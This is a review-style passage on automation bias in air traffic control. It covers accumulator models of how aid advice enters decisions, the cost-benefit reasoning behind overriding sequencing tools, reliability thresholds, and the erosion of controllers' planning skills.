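None of these experiments measured how advice enters a decision. Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues tried to measure this in *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, using a mathematical model and a task closer to a controller's work.

The analysis used data from 24 psychology students and members of the public in Western Australia, whose average age was 22. On each trial, two aircraft at the same height flew towards a crossing point, and the participant had eight seconds to decide whether they would come within 5 nautical miles of each other. Pairs in conflict would pass within 1.5 miles, and the other pairs would stay at least 8.5 miles apart. Each person made 2,400 decisions over two sessions. For half of the decisions, an aid displayed "CONFLICT" or "NON-CONF" under the aircraft labels. It was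 right nine times out of ten, about as often as the participants were on their own.

To discourage blind acceptance, the researchers warned participants that accepting wrong advice would be penalized much more heavily than rejecting correct advice. The scoring formula made the penalty nine times as large, and a participant who always agreed with the aid would have earned no bonus.

| | Without the aid | With the aid |
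|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the advice was correct | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Accuracy when the advice was wrong | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Time to a correct response when the advice was correct | 2.03 s | 2.08 s |
| Time to a correct response when the advice was wrong | 2.02 s | 2.48 s |

(The figures without the aid come from comparable aircraft pairs that participants judged by themselves.)

Accuracy fell by 16 percentage points when the advice was wrong. People who resisted wrong advice took almost half a second longer to reach the right answer than they did without advice, and correct advice did not make them any faster.

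The advice seems to have affected participants' decisions even when they were examining the aircraft. If they had only copied the aid on some trials and ignored it on the rest, copying on 18% of trials would have been enough to lower accuracy to 0.73 when the advice was wrong. But their correct responses on the remaining trials should then have taken about 2.02 seconds, as they would without the aid, and they took 2.48. The same amount of copying would also have raised accuracy with correct advice only to about 0.91, but the observed accuracy was 0.94.

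Strickland and colleagues explain this with a linear ballistic accumulator, a standard model of quick choices between two options. It treats a decision as a race. Evidence for "conflict" builds up in one counter and evidence for "no conflict" in another, each at a steady rate, and the first to reach its threshold determines the response:

response time = (threshold − starting point) ÷ rate + time to see the display and press the key

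The race has five kinds of parameter.

| Parameter | Meaning | What the researchers let vary |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate | How fast evidence for a response builds up | Type of aircraft pair, presence of the aid, and whether its advice was correct |
| Variation in rate | How much the rate changes from one decision to the next | One value per person for the correct response; fixed at 1 for the wrong one |
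| Starting range | How much of a random head start a response can have | One value per person |
| Threshold | How much evidence a response needs | Each response, with and without the aid, in each session |
| Non-decision time | Time for seeing the display and pressing the key | One value per person |

Advice can affect the race between responses in two ways. It can speed up the response it recommends (excitation) or slow down the response it contradicts (inhibition). The difference matters for safety because strong enough excitation could push a response over its threshold without any evidence from the aircraft, and the controller would then in effect be acting on the advice alone. Inhibition only slows one response, so the other still needs evidence from the traffic to win.

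The model closely reproduced both accuracy and the spread of response times. Strickland and colleagues found some excitation but far more inhibition. Expressed as multiples of the uncertainty in each estimate, the inhibition effects were between 9.8 and 13.2, and the excitation effects between 2.1 and 2.7. In simulations from the fitted model, inhibition accounted for most of the benefit of correct advice and most of the harm of wrong advice. Thresholds barely changed, so the aid did not make people noticeably more cautious or hasty. The results did not support a version of the model in which the advice gave its own answer a head start.

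When the advice was correct, evidence for the correct answer built up slightly faster. This is good reason to think the aid changed how participants weighed evidence, because if it had only made them look less carefully, the evidence should have built up more slowly. However, this conclusion depends on the model, since the researchers did not track where anyone looked.

### A race to a threshold of 1

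Leaving out the random variation makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose two aircraft are in conflict, each response needs 1 unit of evidence, and both start from zero. Looking at the aircraft adds 0.8 units per second for "conflict", the correct response, and 0.5 for "no conflict". The controller chooses "conflict" because it reaches the threshold after 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 seconds, while "no conflict" would need 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 seconds.

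Now the aid wrongly displays "NON-CONF". This inhibits the correct response, cutting its rate to 0.45, but leaves the wrong response's rate unchanged. The correct response needs 1 ÷ 0.45 = 2.22 seconds to reach the threshold, so the wrong one reaches it first, at 2 seconds.

| | Correct response ready at | Wrong response ready at | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice (rates 0.8 and 0.5) | 1.25 s | 2.00 s | Correct at 1.25 s |
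| Wrong advice, mild inhibition (0.6 and 0.5) | 1.67 s | 2.00 s | Correct at 1.67 s |
| Wrong advice, strong inhibition (0.45 and 0.5) | 2.22 s | 2.00 s | Wrong at 2.00 s |
| Wrong advice, excitation only (0.8 and 0.85) | 1.25 s | 1.18 s | Wrong at 1.18 s |

The second row shows why participants were slower when they resisted bad advice. The evidence for the right answer still prevailed, but it took longer. The last row shows that excitation would have produced quick errors without slowing correct responses. The observed delay of almost half a second therefore points to inhibition.

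The example's numbers illustrate the mechanism but don't reproduce the data. With fixed rates, strong inhibition produces an error every time. In the full model, the rates vary from one decision to the next, so wrong advice changes the winner in only some races, and accuracy drops from 0.89 to 0.73 rather than to zero. The example's 2 seconds is also the time of a wrong response, whereas the experiment's 2.48 seconds is the average for correct ones.

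Requiring more evidence doesn't correct the decision in this example. If the threshold doubles to 2, the wrong response still comes first, at 4 seconds, compared with 4.44 for the correct one. In the full model, a higher threshold helps somewhat because it reduces the effect of random head starts. But a controller who looks at B and C for longer while the advice keeps holding back "B first" may only take longer to reach the wrong answer. Stronger evidence, such as measurements of the two distances, would help.

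### How much weight is too much

A change in how people weigh evidence is not necessarily a bias, because they should give some weight to an aid that is right nine times out of ten. Participants' accuracy averaged about 0.92 over all the trials with the aid, against 0.89 without it. Those who gained most from correct advice also tended to lose most from wrong advice, with a correlation of 0.79, so someone who would never follow a bad recommendation may also gain little from good ones.

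The weight participants gave the aid looks reasonable if every error counts the same, but slightly too high under the experiment's own scoring. On the average results, a block of 600 decisions with the aid would have earned about 3.10 Australian dollars. A participant who ignored the advice and decided as accurately as people did by hand would have earned about 3.45. Participants could not have worked this out, because they did not know the exact penalty.

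For a controller, the consequences of each error are much less clear. Following a bad order may add four minutes to one flight, and rejecting a good swap may waste a landing slot. The race model doesn't determine the right balance between those errors.

### From two seconds to a landing sequence

Other researchers have tested expert controllers on the task that Strickland and colleagues used, but the participants in this experiment were not controllers, and the model leaves out much of the job. Participants saw only two aircraft and did not have to find them among others. They learned immediately when they had made a mistake. They usually answered in about two seconds, which ended the decision.

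A controller builds a sequence over minutes and can revise it. After tentatively putting C first, the controller may notice that B is closing faster than expected and reverse the order, or ask a colleague. A race model that ends at the first threshold doesn't allow for such changes. It also has only two options, whereas five aircraft can land in 120 different orders, several of which may be perfectly good. The experiment makes it plausible that seeing "C first" weakens the case for "B first" in the controller's mind, but it doesn't show that the effect lasts through several minutes of further evidence.

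Inhibition may not be the usual mechanism when the tool is better than the person using it. Strickland and colleagues expected that people might respond differently to an aid they knew was more accurate than they were, possibly by routinely deciding on its advice alone. In the model, the aid would then supply enough excitation to determine the decision by itself. They also thought the mechanism might change if accepting bad advice had only minor consequences. Both conditions could easily hold for an arrival manager, which handles the timing of many flights at once and whose errors mostly cause delay. The controller would then decide without needing the radar, and so would have no contradiction to weigh. In that case, the decision explanation would lead back to a failure to check.

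### Shortcut or overtrust in AI advice

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), a philosophical paper on newer decision-support systems, discusses a "cognitive heuristic" account of the bias and an "overtrust" account. If people follow bad advice because they trust the system too much, telling them its true error rate should help. But people who follow advice as a shortcut may know the error rate and still act on the advice.

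The older experiments support the shortcut explanation. Skitka's students underestimated their aid but still followed it. In Strickland's experiment, participants' trust ratings were not significantly related to how much correct advice helped them or how much wrong advice hurt them. Rovira and Parasuraman found that controllers' trust ratings stayed level while they got worse at detecting conflicts. Trust may still matter, because a questionnaire completed after the task is an imprecise measure of what someone believed during it.

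AI advice may make the weighing harder for another reason. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) describes the abilities of general-purpose AI as "jagged": a system may do well on some difficult tasks and fail on simpler ones. People often judge how far to trust an adviser by how hard the question is. A controller might reason that software able to schedule forty arrivals can tell which of two jets is closer, so there must be a good reason for putting C first. That reasoning fails even for conventional software here, because C's record contains an old speed. With a jagged system, it would be unsafe even if the data were correct, because success on the hard part of the problem is weak evidence of success on the easy part.

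## The rational explanation: following can be a reasonable bet

A controller who sees that B is closer than C and still brings C in first may be making a good decision that turns out badly. The arrival manager often has a reason for putting the farther aircraft first, and the controller can't investigate every sequence that looks odd. On the rational explanation, even a sensible policy will lead to some failures to override. An observer has to work out what a sensible policy would be before calling one of those failures a lapse.

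### How much checking is enough

Moray and Inagaki made this argument about monitoring in *Attention and complacency* (2000). They said that even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures, because they can't look everywhere at once. Missed failures, which researchers had treated as evidence of complacency, are therefore not enough to show it. A researcher also has to establish the best rate of checking and then show that the person checked less often than that.

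Suppose a controller's best plan is to compare the landing order with the radar every two minutes and to spend the rest of the time keeping aircraft apart. If C's old speed makes the order wrong just after a comparison, the controller will not notice the error for almost two minutes. An observer who froze the screen then would find that the controller had missed the error, even though the controller had done nothing wrong.

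This weakens some of the evidence for the attention explanation. The people who caught only a third of the gauge failures may well have checked too little, but the number they missed can't prove it. Bahner and colleagues used a better standard in their life-support experiment, which was whether people opened every relevant reading, but doing so is the best policy only if the time has no better use.

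*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tried to supply the missing optimum, the best way to divide attention in a simulated flight with several tasks, one of them automated. The model assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention. The researchers applied it to earlier data and found that participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made it less efficient.

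In the same model, the best strategy did not depend on the automation's reliability, which is surprising because a more reliable tool would seem to need fewer checks. The result depends on which penalties the modeller includes, so researchers can disagree about what the best strategy is as well as about whether people fall short of it.

### Whether "complacency" explains anything

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, used complacency as their main example of a "folk model", an everyday notion that passes for a scientific explanation. They argued that such terms replace one label with another and never break the behaviour down into things a researcher could measure. They also argued that folk models are impossible to disprove and that people apply them to situations they were never meant to cover.

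The B and C case shows how the relabelling works. An investigator might say the controller let C through because of complacency, when the only evidence of complacency is that C went through. The investigator would then have learned nothing about the controller that the wrong sequence did not already show.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that researchers can measure the disputed concepts through behaviour, bodily signals and people's own reports, that computer models supplement those measures, and that the concepts are distinct from performance. The last point answers the charge of circularity, because if researchers measure a concept separately from the outcome, they can find that it does not explain the outcome. However, their reply defended situation awareness, workload and trust, and did not defend complacency by name.

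The eye-movement evidence that Parasuraman and Manzey collected two years later is the better defence of the concept of complacency, because it is separate from the missed conflicts. Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism therefore seems right about an accident report that infers complacency from the accident, but much weaker against an experiment that measures checking. Moray and Inagaki's objection applies in both cases, since infrequent checking is a fault only if more frequent checking would have been worth the effort.

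### The odds after a discrepancy

The same reasoning applies once the controller has noticed something odd. Suppose that 2% of an arrival manager's advisories are wrong. A discrepancy appears in 90% of the wrong cases, but also in 5% of the right ones, because a good order can look strange. (These figures are invented for illustration.) Out of 1,000 advisories, the controller would see:

| | Discrepancy | No discrepancy | Total |
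|---|---|---|---|
| Advice wrong | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Advice right | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

A controller who notices a discrepancy is in one of the 67 cases in the first column. The advice is wrong in 18 of those cases, so the probability that it is wrong is 0.018 ÷ 0.067, or about 27%. That is more than 13 times the probability before the controller noticed the discrepancy, but the advice is still probably right.

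Whether to override also depends on the cost of each mistake. Following has a 27% chance of being the wrong choice, and overriding has a 73% chance. Overriding therefore pays only if

cost of wrongly following ÷ cost of wrongly overriding > 0.049 ÷ 0.018 ≈ 2.7

Below that ratio, the best policy is to follow the advice in all 67 cases. An experimenter who counted only the wrong advisories would record 18 commission errors out of 18 visible discrepancies, and could easily conclude that the controller was badly biased. But by following the same policy, the controller would also have kept 49 good landing orders that looked wrong.

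### How the cue and the stakes change the answer

The break-even ratio depends on how often the tool is wrong and how well the discrepancy separates bad advice from good:

break-even ratio = (share of advice that is right ÷ share that is wrong) × (discrepancy rate when right ÷ discrepancy rate when wrong)

| Advice wrong | Discrepancy when wrong | Discrepancy when right | Chance of error after a discrepancy | Break-even cost ratio |
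|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 5% | 27% | 2.7 |
| 2% | 90% | 1% | 65% | 0.5 |
| 2% | 90% | 20% | 8% | 10.9 |
| 2% | 60% | 5% | 20% | 4.1 |
| 0.2% | 90% | 5% | 3.5% | 27.7 |
| 10% | 90% | 5% | 67% | 0.5 |

The rate of false discrepancies makes a large difference. If good sequences look odd only 1% of the time, the controller should override even when the two mistakes are equally serious. Raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% would only lower the ratio from 2.7 to about 2.5. So a controller gains more from knowing why good sequences sometimes look wrong than from getting better at noticing oddities.

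A more accurate tool also makes overriding harder to justify. With one error in 500 advisories, wrongly following would have to do almost 28 times as much harm as wrongly overriding for overriding to be the better choice. A controller who overrides less as the software improves may be responding correctly, although almost all of the few remaining errors then go uncorrected.

The earlier examples give a rough estimate of how much delay each mistake causes in rush traffic. Following the wrong order delays B by 4.2 minutes and the aircraft behind by another 2.6 to 5.2, for a total of 6.8 to 9.4 minutes. If the odd order was instead a good swap, with a large jet ahead of a heavy one, rejecting it would delay the pair by 46 seconds. At Erzberger's rate of two to four times the lost time, it would also delay the aircraft behind by 1.5 to 3.1 minutes, for a total of 2.3 to 3.8 minutes. Wrongly following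 therefore causes about 2.5 to 3 times as much delay as wrongly overriding, which is almost exactly the break-even ratio. With no aircraft behind, the delays are 4.2 minutes and 46 seconds, a ratio of about 5.5, so the controller should override.

But B and C are the same type of jet, so a controller who remembers this can rule out a clever swap. Far fewer good orders would then look wrong in this way, so the discrepancy is much stronger evidence of an error. The controller may also know that the tool has just used an old speed for another flight. If that raises the suspected error rate to 10%, the last row of the table applies, and overriding is clearly the better bet.

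If following the advised order would bring two aircraft too close together, wrongly following it is far worse than if it only caused delay, so the controller should override it even when the probability of error is small. But overriding takes extra work, which is a reason to follow the advice.

### When another look is worth the time

The controller can also check further before deciding. Suppose wrongly following the advice adds three minutes of delay and wrongly overriding it adds one. After a discrepancy, the expected delay is 0.27 × 180 = 48 seconds from following and 0.73 × 60 = 44 seconds from overriding. A check that settled the matter would avoid the smaller of these expected delays, so it would be worth making if it added less than 44 seconds.

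Routinely comparing advisories with the radar, before anything looks odd, saves much less time. A controller who followed every advisory without looking would lose an average of 0.02 × 180 = 3.6 seconds per advisory. Suppose the controller instead compares every advised order with the radar and spends 10 more seconds resolving each discrepancy correctly. Errors that show no discrepancy still add 0.4 seconds per advisory, and the follow-up checks take 0.7. The first comparison therefore saves about 2.6 seconds per advisory, and is worthwhile only if it takes less time than that.

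This calculation treats a second of the controller's attention as equal to a second of aircraft delay, though the two could differ greatly in value. But it shows how a controller can reasonably skip routine checks and still be wrong to ignore a discrepancy they have noticed. The result also depends on the stakes. If wrongly following the advice caused 30 minutes of delay, the routine comparison would be worth about 32 seconds.

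Researchers studying AI advice have reached similar conclusions. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes that people weigh the benefit of engaging with a task against the effort it takes, and tend to over-rely on AI when engaging is not the best strategy. Explanations had often failed to help, possibly because using them took about as much effort as doing the task alone.

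*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) presents a formal model in which a rational person who trusts an AI system may accept its answer even when their own would be more accurate, because the gain in accuracy isn't worth the effort. The paper describes this as a misalignment of incentives and proposes a bonus for independent decisions. Controllers are in a similar position because they do the checking while airlines and passengers bear most of the delay, so following the advice can be reasonable for the controller even if it is a bad policy for the airport.

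*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) treats checking as a separate action from using the AI or solving the problem alone. It counts correcting a wrong answer as part of checking. A controller who finds that the recommended order is bad has to build another one, and the 10-second check above does not include that work.

### Whether people bet this way

People do generally rely more on an aid when it is more accurate than they are. *Adapting to the algorithm* describes experiments with an aid that was right 70% of the time, regardless of how hard the question was. Participants tended to ignore it on easy questions, where they could do better, and to use it on hard ones.

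Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis (2017), in *Traffic Flow Management Tools*, found something similar in a task closer to air traffic control. At the FAA's technical centre, sixteen volunteers with no experience of traffic flow tools rerouted flights around storms. They rated their reliance on the tool at 4.11 out of 10 when its recommendations were poor and 6.48 when they were good. Reliance rose more sharply among the half who had learned in advance when the tool would do well.

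Other results are hard to explain as careful calculation. Woroch and colleagues describe a 2002 laboratory study by Wiegmann in which some participants, told that an aid was 80% reliable, accepted roughly 80% of its recommendations. Psychologists call this probability matching.

Matching may seem to respect the aid's error rate, but it does badly unless the person can tell good advice from bad. With two options and no such ability, a person who accepts 80% of the advice at random is right in two ways:

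- They accept correct advice: 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases.
- They reject wrong advice: 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases.

Someone who follows an 80% reliable tool a random 80% of the time will be correct 68% of the time, compared with 80% for always agreeing. With a 98% reliable tool, matching its reliability in this way would yield about 96% correct, nearly doubling the errors from 2% to 4%. The person would still follow 98% of the bad advice, and 98% of their overrides would reject good advice. There are usually more than two possible landing orders, so even rejecting a bad one doesn't guarantee a good replacement.

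But an agreement rate of 80% does not prove that someone is matching. A person who accepted exactly the 80% of recommendations that were right would have the same agreement rate and score 100%. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates these cases by calculating how well a rational decision-maker would do if they had to accept the AI's advice as often as the participant did. A participant who does worse than that has been relying on the advice on the wrong occasions.

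Many people also fail to make full use of a very accurate aid. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports an experiment in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same face, with help from a system that was 95% accurate. Fewer than half matched or beat the system's score, although anyone could have matched it by always agreeing. Eight people corrected both of the system's errors but overturned two of its correct decisions, so they scored the same as if they had always agreed with it.

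In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) studied aids that were 93% reliable. Earlier research had found that people use such aids less well than they could. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) set out to test one proposed explanation, that people move their decision threshold in the direction of the advice but not far enough.

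Strickland's participants seem to have erred slightly the other way, given the penalties in that experiment. People adjust to reliability, but often too much or too little. The rational explanation is therefore more useful for judging an override than for describing how controllers decide. It also can't justify following the automation for any of Skitka's students who noticed the contradiction, since they knew which source was right.

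### How reliable automation has to be

An aid that is wrong often enough should leave people worse off than no aid at all. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) reports a meta-analysis for the FAA that estimated how reliable an aid must be to help. It combined 34 comparisons from 12 studies, each between people with an imperfect aid and people with the same raw information but no aid. Performance improved with reliability, and the fitted line crossed from harm to benefit at 65% reliability. An earlier analysis by Wickens and Dixon (2007) put the crossover at 70%.

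The estimate is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%, and reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in the results. The only negative effects came from two studies by the same research group on very similar tasks. Without those studies, Rein and colleagues could not have located a crossover. Later writers don't always mention these doubts. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), for example, cites Rein and colleagues for the statement that 67% reliability is associated with performance gains.

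Only one of the 12 studies, Rovira and Parasuraman's experiment with 12 controllers, was about air traffic control. Rein and colleagues calculated that those controllers did about as well with an aid that was 67% reliable as with no aid, and moderately better with one that was 75% reliable. Most of the other studies used novices. Rein and colleagues warn that experienced controllers already perform well without an aid, so one that is right 80% or even 90% of the time might make their performance worse.

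Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, suggest that users can keep depending on an aid that falls below the threshold of about 75% reliability, even though they would do better to ignore it. An aid above the threshold may still cause serious errors. Its reliability is an average that includes all the cases in which it was right, so a controller could do better overall with the tool and still miss nearly every error it makes.

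Measured reliability also depends on which cases are counted. Rein and colleagues examined the FAA's Conflict Probe, software that looks for conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead. For traffic in the Washington region, its best score was 96% if they counted every pair of aircraft that the software had correctly not flagged, and 19% if they counted none of them. Many of those pairs were so far apart that no controller would have worried about them.

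Landing orders raise the same problem. In a long list of arrivals, most neighbouring aircraft are far enough apart that the tool is unlikely to get their order wrong, and counting those pairs makes it look very accurate. A controller deciding between B and C needs the error rate for pairs that are difficult to order. If the tool is wrong 2% of the time overall but 10% of the time on difficult pairs, then when a controller notices a discrepancy in a difficult pair, the chance that the tool is wrong is 67%, not 27%. A controller who relied on the overall figure would follow advice that they should override.

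## The dependence explanation: the controller has no plan of their own

A controller can conclude that the arrival manager is probably wrong about C and still follow it, because they have no other order ready. Swapping two jets is easy on an empty route, but in a rush B and C belong to a queue of perhaps a dozen aircraft, and moving B up changes the spacing behind it. Unlike a controller who planned the queue by hand, one who received it ready-made doesn't already know where B would fit and has to work that out while the aircraft cover about four miles a minute.

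According to the dependence explanation, controllers don't override the advice because they have no plan of their own to replace it. A controller who isn't doing the planning may lose track of the traffic during a shift, and may lose the skill of building a sequence over months or years. A controller who has started to carry out one plan may also be unwilling to switch to another, even a better one. The cause matters because a controller who has lost track of the traffic can catch up in minutes, while one who has lost the skill needs retraining.

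### Solving a conflict someone else found

In May 2015, NASA tested whether controllers solve a problem less well when they did not find it themselves (Mercer, Gomez and colleagues, *Impact of Automation Support on the Conflict Resolution Task*). Eight retired en route controllers, with an average of 24.9 years' experience, worked a simulated high-altitude sector in two ways. In one, they watched the radar as usual and pressed a key when they saw a conflict. In the other, the screen hid all the traffic until software predicted a conflict, then showed everything with the conflicting pair highlighted.

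In both conditions, the controllers decided what to do and instructed the pilots. The software didn't recommend solutions for the controllers to accept or reject, so the comparison is better evidence of how well they knew the traffic than of how much they trusted a tool.

Controllers issued an instruction within 30 seconds in 59% of cases when they found the conflict themselves, and in 49% when the software found it. The gap was a little wider in heavier traffic (64% against 51%).

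This apparent evidence for dependence did not hold up well. The experiment included 20-minute and 60-minute runs. In *How Important is Conflict Detection to the Conflict Resolution Task?*, Mercer, Gabets and colleagues analysed the 60-minute runs separately.

| | Software found the conflict | Controller found the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction within 30 s, all runs | 49% | 59% |
| Instruction within 30 s, 60-minute runs | 51% | 53% |
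| Average time to instruction, 60-minute runs | 44.9 s | 68.1 s |
| Questions about the traffic answered correctly, 60-minute runs | about 72% | 76% |
| Time to answer those questions, 60-minute runs | 7.1 s | 6.1 s |

In the long runs, the advantage in quick responses almost disappeared. On average, controllers were faster when the software had found the conflict, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = .088). The accuracy of their answers to questions about the traffic did not differ significantly either. They took significantly longer to answer when the software detected conflicts, but only by about a second.

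The response times are also hard to compare. A controller who presses the key has probably been watching the pair for a while, so the timing starts after they have done some of the thinking. When the screen came on by itself, controllers had to take in the whole picture first, sometimes through overlapping labels they would normally have tidied up earlier.

Screen recordings showed a difference that may matter more for sequencing. When controllers had been watching the traffic all along, they fitted each solution into a larger plan and sometimes delayed an instruction so that later ones would work better. When the traffic had been hidden from them, they tended to fix each conflict soon after it appeared. A landing sequence is also a larger plan, so a controller who has not been following the traffic could keep every pair of aircraft apart and still have no alternative order to offer.

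But the experiment partly forced this behaviour. If a controller turned an aircraft and this removed the conflict, the traffic could vanish from the display before they had put the aircraft back on course. They could bring it back by hand, but a few found this cumbersome, which may have led them to choose simpler changes of height. An arrival manager leaves the radar picture on, so it should affect awareness less.

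### Routine work and the controller's picture

A companion experiment in March 2015 kept the traffic visible. Eight retired controllers looked for conflicts while software took over various other parts of their job. Edwards, Homola and colleagues report in *Multifactor interactions and the air traffic controller* that the controllers took an average of 340 seconds to detect a conflict when the software did everything else, and 282 seconds when they also did the routine tasks, such as accepting aircraft from the neighbouring sector and handing them on to the next. The controllers also answered questions about the traffic faster when they did these tasks, perhaps because accepting each flight by hand made them look at it.

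Doing more by hand did not always help, though. Controllers detected conflicts significantly more slowly when they also had to deal with requests from pilots and other sectors than when they had only the routine tasks. Edwards and colleagues add that a controller with time to spare may choose to wait and see whether two aircraft are in conflict, in which case a late detection would reflect good practice rather than a poor grasp of the traffic.

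In her analysis of archived data from the same simulation, *The Effect of Automating Routine Tasks on Air Traffic Controller Conflict Detection*, Claudatos (2018) found that automating routine tasks did almost no harm to conflict detection. She compared manual and automated tasks at two traffic levels. On average, controllers spotted conflicts 276 seconds before the aircraft came too close when the tasks were manual, and 272 seconds before when they were automated. They detected 96% of the conflicts with the automation and 91% without it. In the heavier traffic, they missed 4% with it and 11% without it.

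The same simulation can seem to show that automation harms awareness or helps it, depending on the measure and the conditions compared. The simulation also automated chores such as handoffs, whereas an arrival manager automates a plan. Automating handoffs gives a controller more time to watch the traffic, but automating the sequencing may remove one of the reasons to watch it.

Controllers may not realise that they have lost track. Claudatos describes a 1999 study by Willems and Truitt in which controllers who only monitored the traffic scored lower on tests of recall and awareness than those who were actively controlling it, but did not report feeling less aware. They would have had no warning that they needed to catch up. (One proposed remedy, from Kim and Borst, in *Situation Awareness Prompts*, is to show timed yes-or-no questions next to the radar.)

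Catching up also takes effort at a bad moment. Claudatos cites a 2015 experiment by Balfe, Sharples and Wilson with six railway signallers. Signalling is closer to sequencing than conflict detection is. Most of the signallers performed better and reported less workload with automation. But after a disruption halfway through, workload rose most sharply with the most advanced tool, which planned the trains' routes. The researchers put this down to the effort of getting back into the task.

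### Before and after the first failure

Sethumadhavan (2009), in *Effects of Automation Types on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness and Performance*, tested what happens when the automation fails. She trained 72 people to use a simple air traffic simulator, and gave each of four groups a different kind of help:

- colour-coded altitudes
- highlighting of possible collisions
- recommendations for avoiding the collisions
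- automatic resolution of the collisions

The group that received recommendations was in the position most like that of a controller with an arrival manager.

When the automation became unreliable, the other three groups, which had more automation, took significantly longer to detect an upcoming collision than the group with colour-coded altitudes. Sethumadhavan also froze the simulation at random moments and asked participants to recreate the traffic from memory, and the colour-coding group did far better. The abstract of her dissertation, *Effects of Levels of Automation on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness*, reports that the other groups' poorer awareness of altitude and destination statistically accounted for their slower detection.

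This is the clearest support for the idea that people given ready-made answers lose the knowledge they need to replace them. However, this kind of analysis can't establish that poor awareness caused the delay. Sethumadhavan measured awareness by how closely participants had kept track of each aircraft's details, so her result fits the attention explanation almost as well. All four groups also had some automation, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have compared with people working entirely by hand.

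Another result better separates the two explanations. Sethumadhavan expected one failure to make people more cautious, and ran another scenario in which the automation failed again. *Less automation better for controllers* (Wood, 2009) reports that the groups with more automation still had lower awareness and were still slower to detect the new failure.

If the only problem were that people had stopped checking, a failure should have fixed much of it, as it did in Manzey's life-support experiments. On the dependence explanation, a person who wants to check also has to know what the traffic should look like. But Wood's account only compares the groups with one another, so people with more automation may have improved after the first failure and had further to catch up.

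### More traffic than one person can plan

Heavy automation can also, by design, leave controllers without a plan of their own. *A Closer Look at Automation Behavior During a Human-in-the-Loop Simulation* (Mercer, Gomez and colleagues) describes a 2012 NASA simulation in which six serving managers and one recently retired manager from FAA control facilities worked with four levels of automation. At the highest level, software detected conflicts, solved most of them and sent the instructions directly to the aircraft. The controllers supervised, and could block the software from acting on a particular aircraft. The simulated traffic had also doubled, from a limit of 18 aircraft per sector to 36.

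A controller who blocks the software has to take over an aircraft and find a safe path for it among all the others. A controller might manage this for one flight, but nobody could keep a complete alternative plan for 36. Claudatos summarises an earlier NASA experiment, published in 2008 by Prevot, Homola and Mercer, in which participants could handle three times the normal traffic only with software that proposed solutions. When they had enough time, the retired controllers among them found solutions that caused less delay than the software's. So a controller's own plan can be worth having, but the controller may be able to make one only when traffic is light enough to manage without the software.

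### Loss of skill over months and years

There is very little direct evidence that sequencing tools erode controllers' skills. The closest is *Air Traffic Controller Competence Retention and Retention Modelling*, by ten Hove, Tillema and Eaglestone, in which five military controllers carried out a complex approach control task and guided an aircraft in by radar in several simulator sessions. But this preliminary study was meant to try out ways of measuring skill decay, and five people are too few to show how fast controllers in general lose their skills.

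The aviation industry assumes that unused skills fade. Controllers usually have to work a minimum number of hours to keep their licences, and SKYbrary's *Minimum Hours in Position* (2025) calls the erosion of knowledge and skill a natural process. When traffic collapsed during the COVID-19 pandemic, *ATM Staff Skills and Knowledge*, guidance from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), warned that controllers might not be able to maintain their skills. Austro Control (2021), Austria's air traffic control provider, reviewed research on how quickly people lose skills without practice.

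These concerns are about controllers who work less. A controller with an arrival manager works full shifts and still gives pilots their headings and speeds, so those skills get daily practice. But the controller gets less practice at deciding the order of arrivals. A rule that counts hours at the radar would not detect this, because the hours are the same whether the controller or the software works out the sequence.

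Some people in aviation think they can already see the effect. *ATC Improv in Decline*, a column in *Flying* magazine, claims that newer controllers are less proficient at steering aircraft by hand because so many flights now follow satellite-based routes. Airline captain McKenney (2014) blames lack of practice more than automation itself, although he thinks the required use of automation is a major reason for that lack of practice. He also points out that some people may never have properly developed the skill they seem to have lost. A controller who trained with an arrival manager from the start might be in that position, in which case a refresher course could not restore the skill.

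The evidence from pilots is better. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual instrument approach and concluded that cockpit automation erodes fine-motor flying skills. But keeping an aircraft on course by hand is a very different skill from planning a queue. *Evaluation of Cognitive Skill Degradation in Flight Planning* tested a more similar skill. Participants planned a flight by hand, then did three practice trials by hand, with automation, or alternating between the two. The same design would suit landing sequences, because it separates the effect of using automation from the effect of not working at all.

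Proof that the skill fades would not show that this prevents overrides. Researchers also need to measure how well people do the task manually and then see how they respond when the automation fails. *Operator selection for human-automation teaming* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2024) describes such a test for conflict detection in simulated air traffic control.

The retired controllers in NASA's experiments are weak evidence against a rapid decline in skill. They found more than 90% of conflicts, even when they had to do routine tasks by hand. But nobody had tested them the same way before they retired, so they may have been better then. They had also learned to control traffic long before the tools that now worry people arrived, so they are a poor guide to controllers who have used such tools for their whole careers.

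### Commitment to a plan already under way

A controller who knows the traffic well and could build a better sequence may also stick with the old one. Gronlund and colleagues link this cognitive rigidity to the sunk-cost effect, in which people continue with something because of what they have already put into it. They expected planners who had worked out a plan in more detail to be less willing to change it.

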